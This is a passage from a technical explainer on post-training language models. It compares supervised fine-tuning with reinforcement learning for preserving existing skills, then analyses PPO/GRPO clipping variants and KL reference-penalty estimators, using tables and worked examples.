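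Self-SFT trains on responses from the starting model throughout, so they grow out of date as the model changes. Chen and colleagues instead generated fresh responses at the start of each epoch, a method they call Iterative-SFT. With this method, two Qwen models matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy with little or no forgetting. The comparison between Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT gives the clearest support for on-policy data, because both methods imitate the model's own correct answers. It also suggests that the data needn't be perfectly fresh, which matters because generating responses at every step takes a lot of compute.

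Chen and colleagues propose that on-policy data helps preserve existing capabilities because it makes training "mode-seeking". SFT minimises forward divergence from the target behaviour, so the model has to spread its probability over everything in the examples. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse divergence, which lets the model concentrate its probability on one region that works. Intuitively, though, spreading probability out should preserve more of the model's existing capabilities.

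A simulation tested this intuition using bell curves to represent old and new skills. When the model was a single curve, SFT preserved more of the old skills. Learning the new task reduced the model's overlap with the old one by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement learning. The model was then given two curves, one covering the old skills and another at some distance from the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the old one largely intact, whereas SFT took probability from the old curve, reducing the overlap by 0.12. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was farther away. A language model probably resembles the two-curve case more closely, but none of these language-model experiments separates the effect of mode-seeking from that of on-policy data.

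### Changes in the weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints before and after training. Reinforcement learning and related preference-training methods left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Even after more than 8,000 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero shared 86% of its weights with its base model. The changes were scattered across nearly every layer. Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that changing fewer weights might explain why reinforcement learning preserves more of a model's existing capabilities.

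Rounding accounts for much of this sparsity. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, the available values are about 0.00012 apart, so a total change of less than half that amount can disappear in rounding. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the model performed just as well and the sparsity vanished.

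Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that rounding only partly explains why reinforcement learning leaves so many weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001, which can misjudge very small weights, so Zhu's team scaled the threshold to each weight's size. They still found far more unchanged weights after reinforcement learning (36% to 92%) than after SFT (0.6% to 18.8%). Raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity. But the training software already sums gradients in 32-bit precision, so they think reinforcement learning must also favour some weights over others.

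To see which weights each method changed, researchers used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Supervised fine-tuning rotated the strongest directions and changed their strengths, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged and mostly altered weights that contribute little to them. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed similar sets of weights. In one layer, the overlap was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

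Zhu and colleagues then rotated or reordered the weights in two layers without changing the model's function. The overlap between runs fell to chance in those layers but stayed high in the others. This is good evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates. It doesn't show that the pattern protects old skills, and in the digit experiment no measure of weight change explained more than 58% of the variation in forgetting.

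Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a model's internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through models with similar accuracy on the new task and checked which paragraphs each model represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the starting model, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56.

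*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model used for chemistry questions. Attention heads are the components that carry information between tokens. The model still used about 52% of these heads after supervised fine-tuning and about 68% after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its old skills, even though its KL divergence was larger than that of the supervised fine-tuning model.

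The results from Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't necessarily contradict the link between divergence and forgetting, because they measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so their results don't show which method would have preserved more from the same starting point.

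### How much better SFT can do

Joshi and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had simply trained too aggressively with SFT. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update). As before, each cell gives the gain on the trained task and then the average change elsewhere, in points:

| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
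|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model on general knowledge, cutting the SFT learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 128 to 16 eliminated a 33-point loss and improved the gain. GRPO still preserved more than SFT in the 1-billion-parameter model. Joshi and colleagues looked for better SFT settings but ran GRPO with only one configuration per task, so GRPO might also have done better elsewhere with more tuning.

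The later study took the original learning rates from Chen and colleagues' released training script. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate in the script is ten times the one listed in the *Retaining by Doing* appendix, so it is unclear which setting produced the published losses. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate with Self-SFT, which reduced forgetting, but the model did not learn the task as well, even after ten epochs. The later study's smaller batches may explain the difference, since they allow more updates per epoch.

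Poor tuning explains Shenfeld and colleagues' results less well, because they compared the best trade-offs from a broad search that included low learning rates and small batches. That search covered the SFT setting Joshi and colleagues preferred for chemistry questions. With this setting, Joshi and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy by 34.6 points, while its performance elsewhere fell by an average of only 1.4 points. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported substantial forgetting at high accuracy for a model of that size. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the severe SFT forgetting reported in a later study from Shenfeld's group, and could not identify the reason.

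The 1.4-point average also includes a nine-point fall in instruction following, which a gain in coding partly offset. Across Joshi and colleagues' experiments, scores fell most on tests that require a written response. At the highest learning rate, they fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests such as multiple-choice questions. The model may therefore have kept some of the knowledge even where it could no longer write an acceptable answer.

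On-policy data still helped when the new task was harder to learn. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own response and learns to match the token probabilities of a copy that sees the example answer in its prompt. After tuning, the two methods were about equally good on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With the average loss limited to 3 points, SFT gained at most 7.3 points and self-distillation 18.5.

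A low learning rate isn't always better, though. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on long, verified maths solutions. After one epoch, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was better at maths but worse at following instructions, and a smaller learning rate widened this kind of gap. With eight epochs of training, its instruction-following score reached 68.9%, up from 64.2% before training, and its coding score rose from 37.5% to 55.1%. A team that stopped after one epoch would not have seen that the drop in instruction following was temporary.

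Long training has its own risks. After 16 epochs at a constant learning rate twice as high, scores fell broadly, including in maths. Ren and colleagues also started from base models, which have fewer trained habits to lose than the instruction-tuned models in most of the other studies. That may be why a low learning rate looked helpful in one setting and unhelpful in the other.

The quality of the example answers also mattered. When Ren and colleagues replaced the verified solutions with NuminaMath, a lower-quality maths dataset, the same Qwen model's coding score fell to 20.4% and its instruction-following score to 52.8%. Training on long worked solutions to Countdown puzzles improved its maths and coding, although its instruction-following score fell by about three points. Chen and colleagues saw some of their largest losses after SFT on Countdown, but the game itself is unlikely to be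 the cause. The lack of reasoning in their examples is a more plausible explanation, although the starting models also differed.

The model that wrote the SFT answers may also matter. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which even outperformed the reinforcement-learning models on a hard science test. The researchers attribute this to the closer match between the Qwen teacher and student. But the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions, while the Qwen student was a base model, so Gemma also had more learned behavior to lose.

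SFT can still badly damage a model's existing capabilities. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points on general capabilities. In one example, SFT raised maths accuracy from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the requested format.

### Which method to use

Reinforcement learning is the better first choice when a program can check the answers and the starting model sometimes succeeds. If the model always fails, it may need SFT first to reach the point where it sometimes succeeds. If full reinforcement learning takes too much compute, Iterative-SFT is a compromise. It samples answers from the current model, trains on the correct ones for an epoch, and then samples again.

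If a team has example answers but no checking program, Joshi and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned models favour starting with a small batch and a low learning rate, then choosing the settings by performance on both old and new tasks. Their search began with a batch size of 16 and lowered the learning rate whenever the average loss on old tasks exceeded 2 points. It needed 4 training runs per task, compared with 21 for a full search. It matched the full search's result on two of three tasks and fell 2.7 points short on the third, measured by gain and retention combined.

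In the same study, three tests (general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine. Neither the training loss nor the size of the weight changes indicated severe forgetting. The study does not list KL divergence among the warning signs tried, so it is still worth monitoring.

The example answers deserve as much care as the settings. They should be correct and include the reasoning the model will need later. If several teacher models are available, a short trial with each can show whose answers cause the least forgetting.

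The direct comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning described here used models of at most 14 billion parameters. Shenfeld's and Chen's teams trained for only one or two epochs, and Chen's datasets contained 10,000 to 13,000 prompts. A model trained for thousands of steps has much more time to drift, so developers can't assume that reinforcement learning will preserve its existing skills throughout.

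## Limiting each update by clipping

Most reinforcement-learning methods for language models use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set range in one round of training. Clipping is meant to keep training stable. Stability also matters for preserving existing capabilities, because a run that collapses can lose old skills along with new ones. But clipping doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move from its starting point.

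### Reusing responses from a slightly older model

Generating responses is slow, so teams usually generate a large batch and use it for several updates. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated 1,024 responses at a time and made eight updates with them. After the first update, the current policy $\pi_\theta$ differs from the sampling policy $\mu$, the copy of the model that generated the batch.

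Importance weighting corrects for the difference. If the current policy is twice as likely as the sampling policy to write a response $y$, that response should count twice:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[A(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,A(y)\right]$$

Here $A(y)$ is the response's advantage. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and a product of hundreds of ratios varies wildly from one response to the next. Practical methods therefore give each token its own ratio,

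$$r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

and maximise the average of $r_tA_t$. At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. After that it is only an approximation, because it ignores how changing an early token alters the text that later tokens have to continue.

The approximation also doesn't limit how far the policy can change. When the advantage is positive, $r_tA_t$ grows with $r_t$, so each further update on the same batch pushes the token's probability up again. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested updates with no such limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy much worse than random.

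### The clipped objective

Their solution, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), replaces $r_tA_t$ with

$$\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The clip function leaves a ratio alone inside the range and moves it to the nearest edge otherwise. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a ratio of 1.3 becomes 1.2 and a ratio of 0.7 becomes 0.8. Outside the range there are four cases:

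| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No further push up |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Still pushed up |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Still pushed down |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No further push down |

When the clipped term is the smaller of the two, the objective is flat and the gradient is zero. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens only if the ratio is outside the clipping range and the update would move it further out. Updates that would move the ratio back toward the range keep their gradient. For example, if a token in a bad response has become 30% more likely, training can still make it less likely.

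On the robot tasks, a clip range of 0.2 scored 0.82, compared with 0.76 for 0.1 and 0.70 for 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. These policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the results are weak evidence about which exact settings suit language models, although 0.2 remains a common choice.

### GRPO in full

PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which instead samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

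$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The last term of the objective, discussed in the next section, penalizes departures from the reference policy. $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and every token in a response gets the same advantage. Dividing by $|y_i|$, the response's length in tokens, gives long and short responses equal weight.

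Suppose the model writes four responses to a problem and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a larger advantage, so a single correct response in 16 would have an advantage of 3.87.

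Suppose a token in the correct response had a probability of 0.30 when the model generated it. With a clip range of 0.2, the token's own gradient pushes that probability up until it reaches 0.36. If a token in a wrong response started at the same probability, its own gradient pushes the probability down until it reaches 0.24. The size of the advantage affects how fast the probability changes but not where the push stops.

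If all four responses are equally long and start with the same word, their effects on that word's probability cancel out, because the advantages add up to zero. Updates for other prompts might still raise the word's ratio above 1.2. Clipping would then stop the correct response from raising the word's probability further, while the three wrong ones would keep lowering it.

### A limit that moves with the model

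The limits of 0.24 and 0.36 apply only to the current batch. Before the next one, the algorithm copies the current policy and uses the copy as the new sampling policy, so every ratio starts again at 1. Clipping alone would let a token that gains the full 20% in each batch go from a probability of 0.01 in the starting model to 0.95 after 25 batches. The reference policy stays fixed for much longer, often for the whole run, so only the reference penalty discourages this gradual drift.

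Clipping may have no effect if a team makes only one update per batch. The DeepSeekMath run worked this way, so every ratio should have been 1 when the algorithm computed the gradient. Clipping therefore can't explain why its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and did better on every other maths benchmark in the paper, including Chinese ones that the reinforcement-learning data did not cover.

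Even within one batch, clipping doesn't enforce a maximum ratio. Schulman and colleagues wrote that it "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the range, which is a weaker effect. There are several ways for a ratio to end up outside anyway:

- The algorithm checks the ratio before an update, not after it. A token at 1.0 can jump to 1.5 in one large step.
- All tokens share the same parameters. After a token's own gradient has stopped, updates for other tokens can keep moving it.
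- The ratios cover only the tokens that the model sampled. Tokens it might have chosen at the same point can change without any check.

Once a ratio has moved outside the clipping range, clipping usually doesn't push it back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a missing "corrective signal". *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is not a true constraint on distance, and cites earlier work in which clipping failed to control updates.

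Clipping also fails to limit some downward pushes. If a token in a wrong response has a ratio of 50, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, and the token gets a downward push 50 times the normal size. Many training programs therefore use "dual clipping", which caps the ratio in this case too. Cai and colleagues set that cap at 10.

### Why a ratio is a poor measure of distance

At any point in a response, the total variation distance between the two policies' next-token distributions is

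$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}=\tfrac12\sum_{a}|\pi_\theta(a)-\mu(a)|=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\,|r(a)-1|\,\big]$$

The true distance is an average over every token the model might have chosen, but clipping uses only the ratio of the one it did choose. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes the ratio a very noisy estimate. It also depends heavily on how likely the token was to begin with:

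| Change in a token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Outside a clip range of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.10 | No, exactly at the edge |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | No |
| 0.10 to 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Yes |

The largest change in the table is not clipped, while the smallest is far outside the clipping range. In another example, from *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a token's probability can rise only from 0.08 to 0.096 before its gradient stops. For a token that starts above about 0.83, the upper limit has no effect because it is greater than 1.

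A tight limit on each token's ratio can also allow a large change in the probability of a long response, because the ratios multiply. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, none comes close to the limit, but the whole response becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as likely. The model's behaviour may still change little, since any particular 1,000-token response was extremely unlikely at first. Not every response can become more likely, because the whole-response ratios must average 1 under the sampling policy.

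The theory that inspired PPO has the same difficulty. It says that updates will improve the reward if the policy stays within a "trust region", a small distance from the sampling policy. For a response of $T$ tokens, Qi and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L'_\mu(\pi)-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $L'_\mu$ is the improvement that the token-by-token approximation predicts, $\xi$ is the largest possible reward and $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation distance at any point. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1 and a response has 1,000 tokens. If $D_{\max}$ is 0.15, the final term is about 45,000, so the formula guarantees nothing. To reduce it to 0.1, $D_{\max}$ would have to be about 0.0002. The theory gives a reason to keep updates small, but it can't certify the settings that teams actually use. It also concerns only the reward. A policy can satisfy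 it perfectly on maths problems and still get worse at French.

### Giving rare tokens more room

Several variants of clipping are designed to avoid holding back unlikely tokens. *DAPO* (2025) uses separate lower and upper limits, and later studies that adopt its approach typically allow ratios from 0.8 to 1.28. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains that the higher upper limit is meant to help unlikely tokens that might start a new line of reasoning. The extra room is small, though, since a token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012.

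The limits also affect entropy, a measure of how varied the model's token choices are. When entropy collapses, the model writes nearly the same response every time, and methods it used only occasionally may disappear. Li and colleagues discuss a result by Park and co-workers that the upper limit tends to reduce entropy and the lower limit tends to increase it. When the limits are equal, the upper limit has the stronger effect, so entropy falls even if the rewards are random. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that raising the upper limit only delays the collapse and can make training unstable later.

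Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with the upper limit, the lower limit, or both removed for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but then entropy collapsed and performance dropped. Removing both gave the best combination of speed and stability.

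*MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that ordinary clipping removed certain tokens from training after the first update on a batch, and identifies this as the main cause of poor learning in the model. The paper introduces CISPO, which caps the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight on the gradient. If the cap is 2, a token with a ratio of 5 in a correct response still gets an upward push, with a weight of 2. Every token therefore keeps contributing to the update, but the incentive to move its probability further never disappears.

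The evidence on CISPO is mixed. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and co-workers in which CISPO had the best final performance of recent algorithms, and MiniMax continued to use a version of it in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). In other researchers' tests, training with it sometimes collapsed.

### Clipping whole responses

A checking program gives one reward to the whole response, so it may make sense to clip the whole response too. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, does this with the geometric mean of the token ratios:

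$$s_i=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y_i|}r_{i,t}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

If all 1,000 tokens in a response have a ratio of 1.01, then $s_i$ is 1.01. If one token has a ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1, $s_i$ is only 1.005. A single unusual token therefore can't dominate $s_i$, but a clip range of 0.2 would impose almost no limit, because it would let the probability of a 1,000-token response grow by a factor of about 10⁷⁹. GSPO's clip ranges have to be much narrower than GRPO's, so a team can't copy settings from one method to the other.

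When a response goes outside the clipping range, GSPO stops the gradient for all of its tokens. *HISPO* (2026) criticises this for treating a long chain of reasoning as a single unit. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GSPO, with and without the importance weights, and kept the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the clipping matters more than the weights.

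### Limiting the probability moved

In 2026, several groups replaced the ratio with a more direct measure of distance. The simplest version of Qi and colleagues' method, DPPO, stops the gradient when the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_\theta-\mu|$, is above a threshold $\delta$ and the update would increase that change. With a threshold of 0.15, it blocks the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 that ordinary clipping misses and allows the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01.

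This is a better measure of distance, but it may not preserve rarely used skills any better. In the earlier geometry example, a model uses a classical proof in 10% of attempts. Suppose the first token of each attempt decides the method. Ordinary clipping stops the downward push on the classical proof's first token once its probability reaches 0.08. DPPO with a threshold of 0.15 never stops it, because even a fall to zero changes the probability by only 0.10. A single batch could in principle remove the classical proof, but whether this happens in practice is an open question.

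The first experiment supporting DPPO tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least sometimes. A sound algorithm should therefore reach nearly 100% accuracy. DPPO did, while CISPO and a method with no limit on its updates both collapsed, even with a very low learning rate. The test measures only training reward, but it has some bearing on preservation because a model that collapses here fails at problems it used to solve.

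The researchers then looked for the updates that destabilised training. In the method without a limit, they blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a wrong response. This was enough to stabilise training, although these updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. They suggest that penalising tokens the model considers likely may corrupt its internal knowledge. That would matter a great deal for preserving capabilities, but they did not test the model's knowledge in this experiment.

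Stability also depended on which probabilities the researchers used for comparison. Most teams generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even when the weights are identical. Many open-source implementations recalculate the sampling policy's probabilities with the training program. When the researchers did this with DPPO, a previously stable run collapsed. They recommend using the probabilities recorded during generation, which also reduces the computation needed for training by about 25%.

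Later methods in 2026 changed other parts of the rule:

- CPPO, from Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, limits how much change can build up along a response. It also sets stricter limits on early tokens, because they affect everything that follows.
- DRPO, from Yao and colleagues, replaces the sudden cut-off with a gradual one. The gradient shrinks as a token approaches the threshold and reverses beyond it. With a threshold of 0.2, a token whose probability has moved by 0.3 in total gets a pull back at half the normal strength.
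- Li and colleagues keep a clip range but calculate it from a chosen divergence, so that unlikely tokens get a wider range.
- Wu and colleagues stop the gradient when $r-1-\ln r$ gets too large. This is equivalent to uneven clip limits. A lower limit of 0.8, for instance, goes with an upper limit of about 1.23.
- Zhou and colleagues predict whether an update will increase the divergence over all tokens. An update can move the sampled token further away while bringing the distribution as a whole closer.

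Suppose CPPO's threshold for each token is 0.15 and the allowed average along the response is 0.015. If the first 100 tokens have moved by an average of 0.016, their total of 1.6 exceeds the budget of 1.5. The next token's limit then drops from 0.15 to 0.05, ignoring the small adjustment for position.

DRPO builds on *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), which applied the same gradual approach to the ratio. For the token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, Simple Policy Optimization with a range of 0.2 would multiply the gradient by −494, while DRPO with a threshold of 0.2 multiplies it by 0.95.

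### What the comparisons measured

Mao and colleagues trained four Qwen models on about 17,000 maths problems and tested them on three years of the AIME competition. The scores are average accuracies in per cent, and the GRPO runs used DAPO's higher upper limit:

| Method | 1.7B, post-trained | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | Collapsed |
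| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The three competitions have only 90 questions in total, and each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same questions. Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence. The gap between GRPO and the divergence-based methods on the 30-billion-parameter model is much harder to attribute to chance. That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network, and such models are especially prone to unstable training.

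Cai and colleagues compared more methods on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model. They trained it separately on maths and on code, with no reference penalty, and averaged four tests in each subject:

| Method | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.2 | 28.3 |
| GRPO, equal limits | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| CISPO | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| DAPO's uneven limits | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| GSPO | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| DPPO | 39.0 | 53.8 |
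| Their best version | 41.5 | 59.7 |

Their best version multiplies each token's log-ratio by its probability under the sampling policy, so a rare token's probability can change by a large factor before it reaches the limit. The choice of clipping method made a large difference in maths and a smaller one in code. One divergence-based version scored 34.8 in maths, which was no improvement on GSPO. With ordinary ratio limits, entropy quickly fell towards zero and scores levelled off early. The best methods kept entropy moderate, and their scores continued to improve.

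None of these numbers measures how much of the model's earlier ability survived. The main experiments behind the new clipping methods measure reward, stability, entropy and accuracy on the kind of task the model was learning. Cai and colleagues tested their maths models on maths and their code models on code. Testing each on the other subject would have been a simple first check for forgetting. *ACLArena* (2026) trains models on a sequence of tasks, but it uses GSPO at every stage, so it can't show whether another clipping method would preserve more of that ability.

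The choice of clipping method could help or harm the model's existing capabilities. Preventing collapse protects everything the model can do, and maintaining entropy may preserve alternative solutions. But the methods that produce the fastest learning also let the probabilities of unlikely tokens change most in each batch, which could damage other skills. Comparing two clipping methods on unrelated skills, after equal gains on the new task, would show which effect is larger.

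Until someone runs that comparison, it makes sense to choose a clipping method for stability and to protect existing skills by other means. During training, a team can log the share of tokens whose gradient is set to zero by clipping and the average change in token probability since generation. If clipping removes almost no gradients, adjusting the clip range will have little effect, and lowering the learning rate is a more direct way to make updates smaller.

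## Choosing a reference policy and the strength of its penalty

Because clipping doesn't discourage drift over a whole run, many teams also penalize the model for moving away from a reference policy. They have to decide how strong to make the penalty, where to put it in the calculation, and whether to keep the same reference throughout. Developers of open models disagree about all three. Some drop the penalty, while others keep a very weak one and replace the reference during the run.

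### The penalised objective

With the penalty included, training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ (beta) the strength of the penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, the result would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

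Suppose the reference policy solves a problem in 25% of attempts and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The optimal policy solves it in 48% of attempts when beta is 1 and in 99.99% when beta is 0.1.

The formula also shows why the penalty might preserve rarely used skills. Responses with equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference policy. If coordinates and classical proofs both always work, and the reference policy uses coordinates nine times as often, the optimal policy does too. Without the penalty, a policy that no longer uses classical proofs scores just as well.

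The penalty protects the model's behavior only on the prompts used in training, so it may not preserve other skills. InstructGPT's benchmark scores fell despite a penalty. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalty rarely increased forgetting.

### In the reward or in the loss

Computing the divergence over every possible response is infeasible, so training programs estimate it from the tokens the model sampled. PPO-based RLHF programs usually subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a constant when computing gradients. GRPO popularised putting the estimate in the loss instead, so the program differentiates it along with the rest of the loss.

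The two placements give different gradients. When the policy changes, the estimate for each response changes, and so does how often each response occurs. For any estimate $k$, the full gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k]}_{\text{from the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]}_{\text{from the reward}}$$

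Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first part, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. Either part alone can be badly wrong. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed this for penalties in the loss.

### Three estimators

Let $r=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the reference probability of the sampled response divided by its trained probability. This is not the ratio used in clipping. Three estimators are in common use:

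$$k_1=-\ln r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\ln r.$$

On average, k1 and k3 equal the reverse KL divergence exactly. The extra term in k3, $r-1$, averages zero because the reference probabilities add up to 1, and it makes k3 less noisy than k1 when the two policies are close. The average of k2 only approximates the divergence, and the approximation gets worse as the policies move apart.

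The earlier geometry example shows how these averages relate to the gradients. The reference policy uses coordinates in 90% of attempts and a classical proof in 10%, and training has shifted these shares to 99% and 1%. The gradients below are with respect to the log-odds of choosing coordinates. A positive gradient means the penalty makes coordinates less likely, which pulls the policy back towards the reference.

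| Estimator | Coordinates | Classical proof | Average | Gradient from the loss | Gradient from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.095 | −2.303 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.024 |
| k2 | 0.005 | 2.651 | 0.031 | 0.024 | −0.026 |
| k3 | 0.004 | 6.697 | 0.071 | 0.090 | −0.066 |
| Exact reverse KL | | | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

In the loss, k1 contributes only noise, because its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which averages zero since probabilities add up to 1. In the reward, it gives exactly the right gradient. k2 gives the wrong gradient in the reward but the right one in the loss, even though its average is less than half the true divergence.

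In the loss, k3 follows the gradient of a different divergence. Differentiating it gives $(1-r)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and averaging over the trained policy's responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k_3]=-\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

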